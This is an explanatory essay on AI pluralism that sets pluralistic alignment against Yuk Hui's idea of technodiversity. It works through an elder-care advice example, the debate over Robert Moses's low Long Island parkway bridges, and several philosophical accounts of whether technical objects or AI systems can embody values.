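# Diversity of values and diversity of technical systems in debates over AI pluralism

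## Two kinds of diversity and the question of where values are located

Debates over AI pluralism concern how artificial intelligence might serve people who disagree about what matters, without making them more alike. Researchers in pluralistic alignment want one AI system to represent the values of many people. The philosopher Yuk Hui wants several different kinds of technology, which he calls technodiversity. Both the researchers and Hui object to uniformity, but their proposals differ, and whether the two are compatible depends on which part of an AI system its values come from.

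### The care-home question

Suppose a woman's father is eighty-three, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She asks an AI assistant whether he should move to a care home. The assistant weighs his safety against his independence, cautions her about exhausting herself, and assures her that the choice is hers.

One could object that this is a single culture's answer. In many families, a child's duty to look after a parent at home would matter much more than the child's exhaustion. Some evidence supports the objection. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial models of early 2026 ten family and work dilemmas, framed for users from ten countries, and compared the advice with local answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dilemma concerned an eldest child with a career offer abroad and struggling,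 ageing parents. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text.

The direction of this result is easier to trust than its size. There were only ten dilemmas, and two other AI models scored the responses. The size of the gap also depends on putting survey averages and model scores on the same five-point scale, where China scores exactly 1 and Mexico exactly 5 for attitudes to authority. A national average also hides disagreement within a country. In *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction* (2022), Singaporeans responding to a story about care robots held to the ideal of the filial child even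 where a robot would have made the work easier, although the researchers also describe their society as one that teaches people to weigh trade-offs pragmatically.

Someone else might accept the advice but object that the exchange makes the matter one person's decision, because only one person asks and is advised. In a family where the father, brothers and aunts settle such things together, even a reply in favour of filial duty goes to one daughter on her phone. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models handle cultural norms in health questions, lists a Chinese norm of involving the family and perhaps letting a senior relative make the final decision, but its wording makes the norm a trait of "the person", meaning the single user. Every one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas ends with "What should I do?", so even an audit meant to detect individualist advice relies on requests from individuals.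 At least one company intended this focus on the individual. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, quotes an early OpenAI statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". A family can still read the reply together, so the objection needs an argument that the design itself matters.

Pluralistic alignment mainly addresses the complaint about culture. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call for systems "capable of representing a diverse set of human values and perspectives". Such a system could present all the reasonable answers, adopt a stated perspective on request, or match the spread of opinion in a population. They object that standard training fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines the aim as handling conflicting value systems "within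 a single AI framework".

Hui's proposal is closer to the complaint about the exchange. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), Hui argues that technology is "enabled and constrained by particular cosmologies", and that there are therefore many "cosmotechnics", his word for the ways cultures join their moral order to their picture of the cosmos through technical activity. For AI, this means there need not be one standard path of development, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's announcement of his current project, *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant*. Hui also objects to alignment as a goal. He thinks how to make AI follow human norms is the wrong question, since norms differ between cultures and within a single country, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), a summary of a July interview. Pluralistic alignment starts from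 the same differences in norms, but treats them as a reason to align AI with a range of values rather than to reject alignment as a goal.

### How people make a language model

Most current assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start by filtering and cleaning a collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. They also choose an architecture, the mathematical layout that determines how the network turns pieces of words, called tokens, into lists of numbers and combines those lists into a prediction. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

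Training sets the parameters. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has no settled way of giving advice. It might continue the daughter's question with a nurse's reply, three more questions from the same forum, or the next page of a novel.

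Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample conversations for the model to imitate. Then raters, or another AI model applying written principles, compare replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters like replies that dwell on the daughter's own wellbeing, the assistant will produce more of them. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, point out that evaluators usually choose from a limited set of options, so they cannot pick an answer they were never shown. The line between base model and post-training is blurred, because developers often mix conversation-like text into the later stages of the base model's training.

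Some decisions come after the parameters are fixed. A company that offers an assistant usually puts system instructions before the user's words to give the model a role and some limits. The interface determines who can type, how much of earlier conversations the model receives, and what form the reply takes. Offering one account with one text box is an interface decision, and the team that made it may not be the one that trained the model.

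### Value, value pluralism and ontology

A value here is whatever a person, group or system treats as worth pursuing or protecting, as shown by its judgements and choices. Philosophers often use the word in a stronger sense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, but adds that in practice an AI system can only align with somebody's beliefs about value. The definition used here likewise makes no claim about what is actually good. It also leaves open whether an assistant that has a value cares about anything.

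Value pluralism holds that there are several real goods that cannot all be ranked on one scale. This is a claim about value itself, and goes further than the observation that people disagree. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together." Philosophers call two things incommensurable when they "lack a common measure", as Chang (2013) puts it in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*.

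The father's case shows what that means. At home he can come and go as he likes, while in a care home somebody is there when he falls. Suppose his daughter thinks hard and finds neither option better. If the two were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one should decide the matter. But when the care home turns out to have a slightly nicer garden, she is no nearer to a decision, which suggests that liberty and safety were never on one scale. If he does move, the safety he gains does not restore any of the liberty he loses. Berlin insisted, in a passage reproduced on the website Contemporary Thinkers, that it may be right to give up freedom for a greater need, but that what one gives up is still freedom.

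The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism, on which all value systems are equally true. It notes that pluralists disagree about whether values are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. James Griffin denies that pluralism entails incommensurability. Berlin's stronger version, which holds that values are incommensurable, poses a problem for AI because a common form of post-training gives each reply a single score. A model trained that way will trade safety against liberty at some rate, whether or not a correct rate exists.

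A system's ontology is separate from its values. It consists of the things, relations, features and kinds of evidence that the system can represent. Haghighi and colleagues trace the computing use of the word to Tom Gruber, who held that in an AI system "what exists is that which can be represented". To illustrate the idea, they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then said that they were from Iran, then asked in Persian. The style changed, but the tree remained an isolated trunk with branches and no visible roots. Someone who objected to the system's values would criticize the choice of style or landscape, while someone who objected to its ontology would question why a tree is a separate thing that stops at the ground.

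For the care-home question, the corresponding default is the individual person. Haghighi and colleagues also questioned four chatbots of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation and found that, except in answering questions about what a human is, none used any notion of a human beyond a biological individual. They put each question only once, to models that are now old, and the chatbots could describe other views when asked. A language model can mention nearly anything people have written about, so its ontology rarely sets a hard limit on what it can say. The roles available in the exchange are a firmer limit, and none of them belongs to a household.

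### Two senses of location

The question of where the value is located in the reply about the father has two readings, called "causal" and "constitutive" here. Neither is an established term in AI research.

In the causal sense, a value is located in any part of a system, or of the process that made it, where a change to that part alone changes the values the system shows. An experiment can test this by altering one part, keeping everything else fixed, and asking the same question again. Jeripity Venkata's audit contains a small test of this kind. With the dilemmas in Mandarin, adding one sentence saying that the user came from China moved the average score from 3.95 to 3.50, towards collectivist advice. In Portuguese, a sentence naming Brazil moved it slightly the other way, from 4.10 to 4.27. The wording of the prompt therefore has some causal effect, although that effect presumably depends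 on what training had already built into the parameters about China and Brazil. Several parts can pass such a test at once, so a value usually has more than one location in the causal sense.

Outputs can also be misleading. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models on organisational decisions. It reports that in one domain the models were similarly accurate but scored very differently on how well their decision process matched the organisation's. An experimenter who checked only the decisions would have missed this difference.

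In the constitutive sense, a value is located in the assumptions that the system needs to exist in its present form and that determine what can count as a value in it. Gabriel comes close to this idea when he discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. He doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. A system that maximises a total fits naturally with utilitarianism, which does the same. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, since a right is a claim that no total may override. Gabriel concludes that the methods people use to build artificial agents may influence which values they can encode.

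Researchers cannot test a constitutive assumption by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. A reinforcement learner, for example, cannot exist without a reward. Engineers would have to build a different system, with other methods and probably other data, and any of those changes might explain a difference in behaviour. Existing measures may also not apply to the new system. A score for how individualist a piece of advice is presupposes an adviser and a recipient, so it cannot measure the behaviour of a system without those roles. Evidence for a constitutive claim therefore has to be indirect, drawn from conceptual argument, the history of a design, or a system built on other assumptions. Such claims invite fair suspicion, because they are easy to make when no experiment can test them directly.

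### Four combinations

Diversity of values and diversity of technology can vary independently. A company could post-train a hundred copies of one base model to answer the daughter in a hundred ways, each faithful to some community's values, and all of them would still be the same kind of technology. Conversely, an advice program made of hand-written rules has almost nothing technical in common with a language model, yet their makers could adjust both to put a parent's safety first. Products from rival companies belong to one technical lineage if they share starting assumptions, methods and parts.

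| | One technical kind | Several technical kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **One set of values** | The same values throughout one lineage | The same values in different lineages |
| **Many values** | Different values within one lineage | Different values in different lineages |

Diversity of values and diversity of technical systems are logically independent, but they may not be in practice. If Gabriel's doubt is sound, some values will be hard to achieve within a given technical lineage, and representing them may require more than one lineage.

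Nine cases bear on whether that is so. Each is either an example of one kind of diversity changing while the other stays roughly the same, or an argument about what such a change would do. Some are philosophical arguments, and others are experiments or comparisons of existing models. This section uses both because experiments can directly test only the causal sense, while claims about constitution have to be argued over things people have built, including prototypes. One case concerns road bridges rather than computers, because much of the dispute over whether a technical object can hold a value developed around bridges. The nine cases are not a random sample, so the number favouring each side is not evidence for that side.

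## Whether a technical object can hold a value: the bridges of Long Island

The Southern State Parkway takes drivers from New York City towards the beaches of Long Island under a series of low, stone-faced bridges. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, planned the road in 1925. Since 1980, philosophers and sociologists have argued over whether its bridges hold a racist value. People now make similar claims about language models, and it is easier to work out what such a claim requires by starting with a bridge, which is a much simpler object.

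### Winner's two claims

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, took the story of the Long Island bridges from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses. About two hundred overpasses cross the Long Island parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, and buses were twelve feet tall. According to Caro, Moses ordered the bridges built low to keep buses off the parkways. Poorer and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, would have trouble reaching Jones Beach, his public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

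Winner claimed that an object's design can settle a dispute within a community. He called this "politics", meaning arrangements of power and authority, but a decision about who gets to use a beach is also a judgement about whose enjoyment matters. He stressed that such a design takes effect before anyone uses the object for its official purpose. People use an overpass to cross a road, without intending to keep anyone from the beach.

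In one of Winner's less famous examples, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time they had allowed him to replace the skilled men who ran the union. Winner also describes a case with no such motive, the mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but sold for more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner reports that nobody had alleged a plot, and he thought cases like this, where the question of intention hardly arises, were among the most important.

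Winner also claimed, more strongly, that some technologies require a particular form of authority. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which any government, democratic or not, has to keep under a strict chain of command. Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about cotton mills, railways and ships. Winner distinguished these technologies from those that are only "strongly compatible" with an arrangement of power. Advocates of solar energy, for example, say that solar panels are compatible in this way with local democracy. He left open which description fits most large systems, because worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Sweden suggested that hierarchy might be a habit rather than a necessity.

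The claim about design fits the causal sense of location, because one can imagine the same parkway with higher bridges and ask who would have reached the beach. The claim about required authority is closer to the constitutive sense, because the technology could not operate without that authority. Hui's view that infrastructure embeds values depends on something like this second, stronger claim. The bridges cannot support that claim, because Moses could have built them higher and still had a parkway.

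### What Joerges disputed, and what is left

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews, conducted by Caro decades after the event, and found no earlier source. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, described the order to build low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the motive himself.

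Joerges also disputed the effect. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and trucks because their designers thought of them as long parks for pleasure driving, and he knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Fares also kept poorer families away; Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving them to overcrowded Coney Island. Engineers who corresponded with Joerges added that higher bridges would have cost much more and served no traffic.

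Two other critics, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, were blunter and printed a bus timetable in their 1999 reply. They had considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", according to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing. A timetable can show that buses ran, but not why the bridges were built low.

Later measurements of the bridges' height favour Winner's account. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, measured 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period. The Southern State's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reprints parts of a Washington Post article. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives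 his eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. The historian Kenneth Jackson still rejects the story, citing Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. Campanella's measurements don't settle why the bridges were low, since a tighter budget would also have produced lower bridges.

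In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to his critics, Joerges (1999) wrote that Moses's intentions played no significant role in his argument and that his own version of the history was not definitive either. His main point was theoretical. He held that the power people attribute to a built thing lies in its "authorization", the recognised rights that determine who may use it, rather than in its form. On Long Island, the ban on commercial vehicles was one such rule. Another, described in a passage from Caro's book quoted by NYC Urbanism, required buses to have permits to enter the state parks, and Black groups found permits for chartered buses very hard to get.

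This is persuasive about how people were kept out, but Joerges went too far when he wrote that form constrains people only rarely and in trivial ways. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) describes the parkway's physical limits as enforcing the legal restriction on commercial vehicles. In April 2018, a coach full of students drove onto the Southern State despite this restriction and hit an overpass, injuring dozens. The bridge stopped the coach regardless of what Moses had wanted ninety years earlier.

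The ban and the bridges also show a weakness in the causal test for where a value is located. Suppose either was enough to keep buses off the parkway. If engineers had raised every bridge, the ban would still have kept the buses away, and if the state had lifted the ban, the buses still would not have fitted under the bridges. A test that changes one part at a time would therefore not locate the exclusion in either. The same could happen with a language model if either of two training stages was enough to produce the same advice. An experimenter who changed only one stage would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that it did not contribute to the advice.

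### Values only in people

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality thesis, the view that technical objects have no values. Its defenders accept that actions and events involving an object can be good or bad, but deny that the object itself can be. David Sarnoff, who founded the broadcaster NBC, expressed the popular version when he said of modern inventions that "it is the way they are used that determines their value".

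According to the neutrality thesis, the prejudice behind the Long Island bridges belonged to Moses, if he had any, and to the officials who refused permits. This explains why the concrete looks the same whether the motive was race or saving money. Winner's remark about use is somewhat harder for the thesis to accommodate, because drivers who cross the bridges aren't excluding anybody. A defender of neutrality can answer that Moses used the bridges by having them built. That is a fair reply, but it means the value belonged to Moses, who is dead, even though the bridges are still an obstacle.

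Pitt's thesis that values are only in people is tidy but not much help with language models. Suppose the daughter from the care-home example puts her question to two assistants, and only one cautions her about exhausting herself. Her values are the same in both conversations, so they can't explain the difference. Following Pitt, we would look to the developers and raters, who are people and do have values. But a developer who wants to change the advice has to change something in the model or its instructions, and the thesis doesn't help identify what.

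### Values that designers put there

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an object embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and its proper use serves the value because of that design. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody wellbeing, because it does not deliver the wellbeing its makers intended.

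The account usefully separates what designers intended, what the object embodies, and what actually results, which people often confuse. Applied to the bridges, however, it makes the answer depend almost entirely on whether Shapiro told Caro the truth. If he did, and if the bridges helped to keep people away, they embody exclusion. They do not if Vollmer was right about cost, even though their physical design is the same in either case.

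Michael Klenk made this a general objection in 2021. Nobody can see an intention in a finished object, and many intentions could lead to the same design. When several people design an object, it is unclear whose intention counts. A maker can also copy a design exactly but for a different purpose. According to NYC Urbanism, for example, Campanella noted that the Long Island parkway's bridges were modelled on earlier ones in Westchester County, so someone may have copied a design that began as park scenery because it could also serve as a barrier.

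In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems, which he treats as combinations of five kinds of part. Any large technical system has three of these: technical artifacts, human agents, and institutions, meaning the rules people follow. AI adds artificial agents, which act and adapt without direct control, and technical norms, which are rules written in code to govern those agents. As with artifacts, an institution embodies a value if people designed it for that value and following it serves that value. Van de Poel makes an exception for people, who have values and can build them into things, because he thinks it is a category mistake to say that a person embodies a value.

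One can answer Joerges's objection with the longer list of parts. The parkway system consists of bridges, a vehicle ban, a permit rule and the clerks who apply it, and one can ask whether each holds a value. An AI assistant similarly combines a model, a text box, written guidelines for raters and the raters themselves.

The intention condition is hard to apply to the model. Nobody wrote its reply about the father line by line, and next-token training has no target that concerns parents. Van de Poel holds that artificial agents initially embody no values if they acquire their values from their surroundings rather than from a theory their designers supplied. A base model seems to belong in that class, even if it continues a story about an ageing father in the same spirit every time.

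Post-training reintroduces intentions, but it is hard to say which ones. Probably no one intended both the individualist lean Jeripity Venkata found on average and the collectivist lean for Japan. OpenAI's early statement about individual human wills suggests someone there intended a product for the individual user. Whether that counts as designing for individualist advice about elderly parents depends on how broadly one describes the intention, and the account has no rule for how broad the description should be. The raters also add thousands of small preferences of their own.

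Van de Poel saw the problem in a simpler case, a recommender system that steadily pushes people into echo chambers although its designers never intended this. He still requires intention for a system to embody a value, because otherwise every bread knife would embody killing, since it can be used to kill. He argues that once the harm is systematic, designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that if they leave it alone, it fails to embody the opposite, positive value. This seems right about responsibility, but it describes the system's tendency as the lack of a value, and an engineer looking for the source of that tendency would find something present in the parameters.

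He has a good reply to the complaint that values fixed by design could never change. In his view, an artifact is a physical structure together with a plan for its use, so people who write a new plan have redesigned it. McCormick's purchase fits this view well, since there is no sign that the inventors of the moulding machine had unions in mind. An assistant's system instructions also fit it well. Two companies could run identical parameters, one with instructions to involve the family and one without, and their products could embody different values.

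Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that machine learning may also lead a system to adapt in ways that "disembody" the values its designers put in. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that giving the machine its own moral reasoning would not solve this, because he expects it to produce more surprises and less human control. He proposes "meta-values" to govern how such systems change over time.

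### Values in what an object lets people do

Klenk's alternative replaces intention with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature. A flat surface at knee height affords sitting, so a surface that suits a child may be too low for an adult. On Klenk's account, an object embodies a value if it gives some people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. The affordance exists whether or not anyone uses it, so even a rifle left on an empty planet still affords shooting.

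This suits the bridges better than the intention condition does. Their height can be measured, and a low bridge lets a park authority keep buses out without posting a guard. It does so for whoever controls the parks, including officials who have never heard of Moses. An object's value also depends on conditions, so it can change while the object stays the same. One of Joerges's correspondents pointed out that by the 1920s cheap second-hand cars had put driving within reach of working-class families, and the bridges mattered a little less to every family that bought one.

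The drawback of this view is that it attributes too many values to objects. Klenk considers a spoon, which someone could, with difficulty, use to kill, and concedes that a spoon and a rifle cannot embody the same value to the same degree. The view therefore needs a measure of degree, presumably one that reflects how easily people can perform the relevant action with the object in ordinary circumstances.

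The spoon problem is most severe for a language model, which affords almost anything that people do with text. The daughter could ask for the strongest case for keeping her father at home and get it. Klenk also defines an affordance by what becomes more likely when a person *aims* at it, and the daughter got individualist advice from an open question, without aiming at it. His theory therefore has trouble supporting the cultural objection to the assistant. It gives much better support to the objection that only one person asks and is advised. A user account with one text box lets one person settle a family matter alone. It offers the father and the brothers much less, whatever the reply contains and whatever the designers intended.

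### Alignment as a relation between parties

More recently, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, shifts the focus from the object to the people it serves. He borrows the economist's model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. An employer and an employee each bring their own interests to the arrangement, but an AI agent, LaCroix writes, "has no inherent values". Its so-called values are its objective functions, the mathematical targets that humans program into it, and he puts the word in quotation marks when he applies it to the machine.

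On this analysis, alignment can fail in three ways. The objective may be a poor stand-in for what people want, the people relying on the system may be unable to check what it does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, software meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been as much as where crime occurs. The software therefore sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whose residents have the least power to correct it.

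LaCroix assigns inherent values to the human principals and programmed "values" to the model. He places alignment, rather than values, in the arrangement among the parties, and calls it an outcome of how people specify objectives, how information is distributed and whose interests count in practice. The same model can therefore be well aligned for one party and badly aligned for another. This description fits the bridges, and applying it doesn't require a theory of whether concrete can hold values. The bridges suited car owners and failed bus passengers, so it would make little sense to ask whether they were aligned "in the abstract".

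LaCroix's account of the model itself is weaker. "Programmed" is a reasonable word for an objective function, but developers did not program the caution about exhaustion, and two models with the same next-token formula could give opposite advice. He partly allows for this, since he counts training data among the imperfect stand-ins for what people want. But if a system's choices are enough to show that it has a value, a model can have a value that is not in its objective function and that no principal holds.

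The difference has practical consequences. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, to be managed by institutions in which affected people can contest how a system is built and judged. Suppose a company did this and gave families from Lagos and Osaka a real say over its assistant. They could establish that the advice about ageing parents was wrong for them and insist on a change. The engineers would still have to find out whether to change the instructions, the raters' guidelines, the training text or the text box.

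## Yuk Hui's argument for several technologies

Changing the instructions, the guidelines, the training text or the text box would still leave those families with a language model. Yuk Hui argues that people should be able to have other kinds of technology too. He studied computer engineering in Hong Kong and then completed a doctorate in London under the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui Publishes New Book Kant Machine*. He worked out most of his argument before ChatGPT existed. He begins with tools in general and asks whether technology is the same thing everywhere.

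### One technology or many

Immanuel Kant used the word "antinomy" for a pair of contradictory claims that both seem provable. In *The Question Concerning Technology In China* (2016), Hui constructs an antinomy about technics, his word for all forms of making and practice. The first claim is that technics is universal among human beings, because tools extend the body and store memory outside it, and any differences between places come from local circumstances. The second claim is that technics is not universal, because each culture's understanding of the cosmos shapes its technologies, which can develop in their own way only within that understanding.

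The first claim comes largely from the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. The wheel is a technical tendency, something humans were bound to invent. Whether a wheel has spokes is a technical fact, which depends on thousands of coincidences in the inventors' surroundings. Hui admires this work but doubts that surroundings alone explain why technologies diverged as they did, and adds cosmology as a further cause.

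Hui starts by comparing Greek and Chinese myths. In the Greek myth, the Titan Prometheus steals fire for human beings and Zeus punishes him for it. In the Chinese myths, people get their skills from ancient tribal leaders who were later honoured as gods, without any theft or rebellion. One of these leaders, Shennong, risked poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to learn which were edible. Hui concludes that the two traditions had different ideas about making things, and proposes that technics, as certain European philosophers define it, never existed in China.

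Hui accepts that the Chinese had machines, and his 2017 essay on cosmotechnics includes a diagram of Su Song's eleventh-century clock tower, with its waterwheel and chain drive. His proposal concerns the concept under which people built such things. But he would still need to show that a different concept leads to different machines, and myths about the origin of fire can't establish that. The two halves of the antinomy also need not conflict, because all human beings may extend their bodies with tools while holding different ideas about what they are doing.

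Hui responds to the antinomy by arguing that technics is always cosmotechnics, meaning that making things always joins a morality to a cosmology. He stresses that the morality, the cosmology and the way they are joined all vary between cultures. On this view, no technology is culturally neutral. The modern West also has a cosmotechnics, which separates nature from culture and treats nature as what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called "standing-reserve", a stock of things to measure and use.

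A modern device can also belong to a cosmotechnics. Hui borrows an example from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who admired how a television antenna points at a distant transmitter and so connects a human network to the geography of a region.

### The butcher and the physician

Hui's main example is Pao Ding, a butcher in the ancient Daoist text *Zhuangzi*, who explains to Duke Wen Huei how he cuts up an ox. At first he saw only the whole animal. After three years he saw its parts, and now he works by intuition, without looking, and slides the blade into the gaps between bones and tendons. He says a good butcher needs a new knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one needs a new knife every month because he cuts through bones. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still looks newly sharpened. The duke replies that Pao Ding's account has taught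 him how to live.

Hui interprets the story through two Chinese terms. *Qi* means a tool or utensil, something that takes up space. *Dao* means the way, and a classical text places it "above forms" and tools below them. Pao Ding says he loves the dao more than his skill. Hui takes this to mean that perfecting a tool, or even a skill, is not enough to perfect technics. An engineer with a blunt knife might look for harder steel, but Pao Ding looks for the gaps between the joints, and his knife fully becomes a knife because he never forces it.

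But all three butchers could be using the same kind of knife. The difference is in the men, so the story also fits the view that only people have values. Hui says its concept of technics is "detached from the technical object" and warns that the story is only an example from antiquity. The story is good evidence that one tool can belong to different practices. Technodiversity also requires different tools, and the story is weak evidence for those.

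Chinese medicine is a better example. Its practitioners describe the body in terms of Chinese cosmology, which includes yin and yang, the five elements and an energy called *ch'i* (a different word from the *qi* that means tool). In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview with Gardels, Hui said that modern Western medicine treats the body mechanistically, whereas Chinese medicine tries to foster harmony within it. Here the cosmology affects what a physician can diagnose. Disharmony among the elements is a possible diagnosis in Chinese medicine but not in Western medicine, and giving a Western surgeon different values would not change that. The two systems therefore differ in ontology. However, Hui's comparison leaves out how well each treatment works. A patient with an infection will care more about that than about vocabulary, so a case for plural technologies needs to address it.

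Both examples could be criticized as cultural essentialism, the mistake of giving a whole culture one fixed character. Hui told Gardels, "at risk of oversimplification", that Chinese thought is fundamentally relational, while Western thought since the Greeks has been about substance. He granted that such broad generalizations have exceptions. His historical writing is more careful. Hui notes there that the relation between qi and dao changed with the decline of the Zhou dynasty, the spread of Buddhism and modernization. He also notes that the vessel is crucial to Confucian ritual, whereas Pao Ding treats his knife as secondary, so even classical China had more than one view of tools.

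That answers the objection that he treats traditions as timeless, but it doesn't settle who may speak for a tradition today. Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, a reply to Hui's latest book, warns that appeals to national or cultural values risk treating divided communities as homogeneous. Hui's own complaint about alignment supports Lee's warning. If disagreement within a country makes it doubtful that one set of norms could suit an AI system there, it is just as doubtful that one cosmotechnics could.

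### Culture without technology

The most important step for AI is Hui's (2020) argument, in *For a Planetary Thinking*, that the multicultural diversity promised by globalization depends on separating technology from culture. This separation makes technology look like one universal thing and reduces culture to "technology-free" rituals, customs and cuisines. In a story Hui repeats from the historian Arnold Toynbee, East Asian countries turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because the Europeans wanted to export both their religion and their technology. In the nineteenth century the Europeans brought only technology, and the same countries accepted it as a neutral force that their own thought could master.

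Hui calls this naive. Infrastructure, he writes, "embeds complex sets of axiological, epistemological, and ontological assumptions", meaning assumptions about value, knowledge and being. His example of food delivery platforms illustrates this well, although he uses it to make a point about labour. The platforms promise "authentic" dishes at home, while riders risk traffic accidents to meet targets because the system monitors and punishes them through data. Customers can choose from many cuisines, but every dish arrives through a system built on the same assumptions about what a rider is and what counts as a good delivery.

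The essay does not discuss language models, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a company post-trains one model to give different advice about elderly parents in Nigeria and Japan. The company is treating the model the way the countries in Toynbee's story treated European machines, as a neutral tool to which people can add their own values. The values are like the cuisines, and the model is like the delivery platform. A daughter in Osaka might get a thoroughly Confucian reply about her father, but the system's design would still rest on the assumptions that a value is something raters can identify by comparing replies, that knowledge is what people have written down, and that the person to advise is the account holder.

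Lee gives a more technical account of such assumptions. Before training begins, a model has an architecture, a way of dividing text into tokens, an objective and a method for adjusting its parameters. These determine what counts as data, which relations the network can compute and how its errors are measured. Lee is criticizing Hui's history of AI, but this list makes Hui's claim about infrastructure much more specific. Developers normally leave these parts unchanged when they add plural values in post-training.

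It is hard to dispute the modest conclusion that plural values leave the underlying technology as it was. Hui's remark about infrastructure doesn't establish the much stronger conclusion that this technology keeps some values out altogether, whatever developers do later. A personal account with one text box favours a daughter over her brothers, but engineers could redesign the account and keep the model, and nothing about dividing text into tokens obviously favours her.

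Hui's direct comments on language models fit the modest conclusion better, because what he asks for doesn't require a separate kind of AI for every cosmology. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) criticizes people who dismiss ChatGPT as a mechanical rule-follower. He describes today's machines as "recursive", meaning they use feedback from their results to adjust how they operate. He asks people to stop seeing machines as imitation humans, and to understand the present technology well enough to integrate it with "diverse human realities". He does not ask for a halt to AI development.

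Lee points out that the account of recursion is too loose. Training a model and generating a reply both return to an earlier state, but only training normally changes the parameters. This difference matters for the question of values because a user who argues with an assistant about filial duty may change its next reply without changing the model.

Hui is more pessimistic in *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), where he writes that traditions nobody can digitize will gradually die out. Pao Ding's skill is an example of what might be lost, though applying Hui's claim to him is again an inference. A model trained on the *Zhuangzi* can retell his story, but he says his knowledge of the ox came from years of cutting, and very little of it is in the text.

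### Bashir's argument against Gabriel

Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, uses Hui to question Iason Gabriel's account of alignment. Gabriel separates the technical problem of aligning AI from the normative question of whose values to choose. Because reasonable people disagree, he looks for procedures that everyone could accept as fair, even people who dislike the result. Bashir admires this work but worries about who would control the procedures. He also doubts that people with incompatible commitments could design them from neutral ground.

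His main example is *tianxia*, usually translated as "all under heaven". On Bashir's account of Hui, a government's legitimacy under *tianxia* came from its alignment with the cosmos rather than from fair procedure. If a society understood technology in the same way, people would fit it to the moral order as they made it, and the question "aligned with whose values?" might never come up separately. Bashir concludes that alignment works "downstream" of decisions about how people conceive and build a technology, so its makers have already built in some values by the time anyone asks whose values it should reflect. He also cites Tom Mullaney's history of the Chinese typewriter to argue that people's concept of a machine limits what it can do, and for whom.

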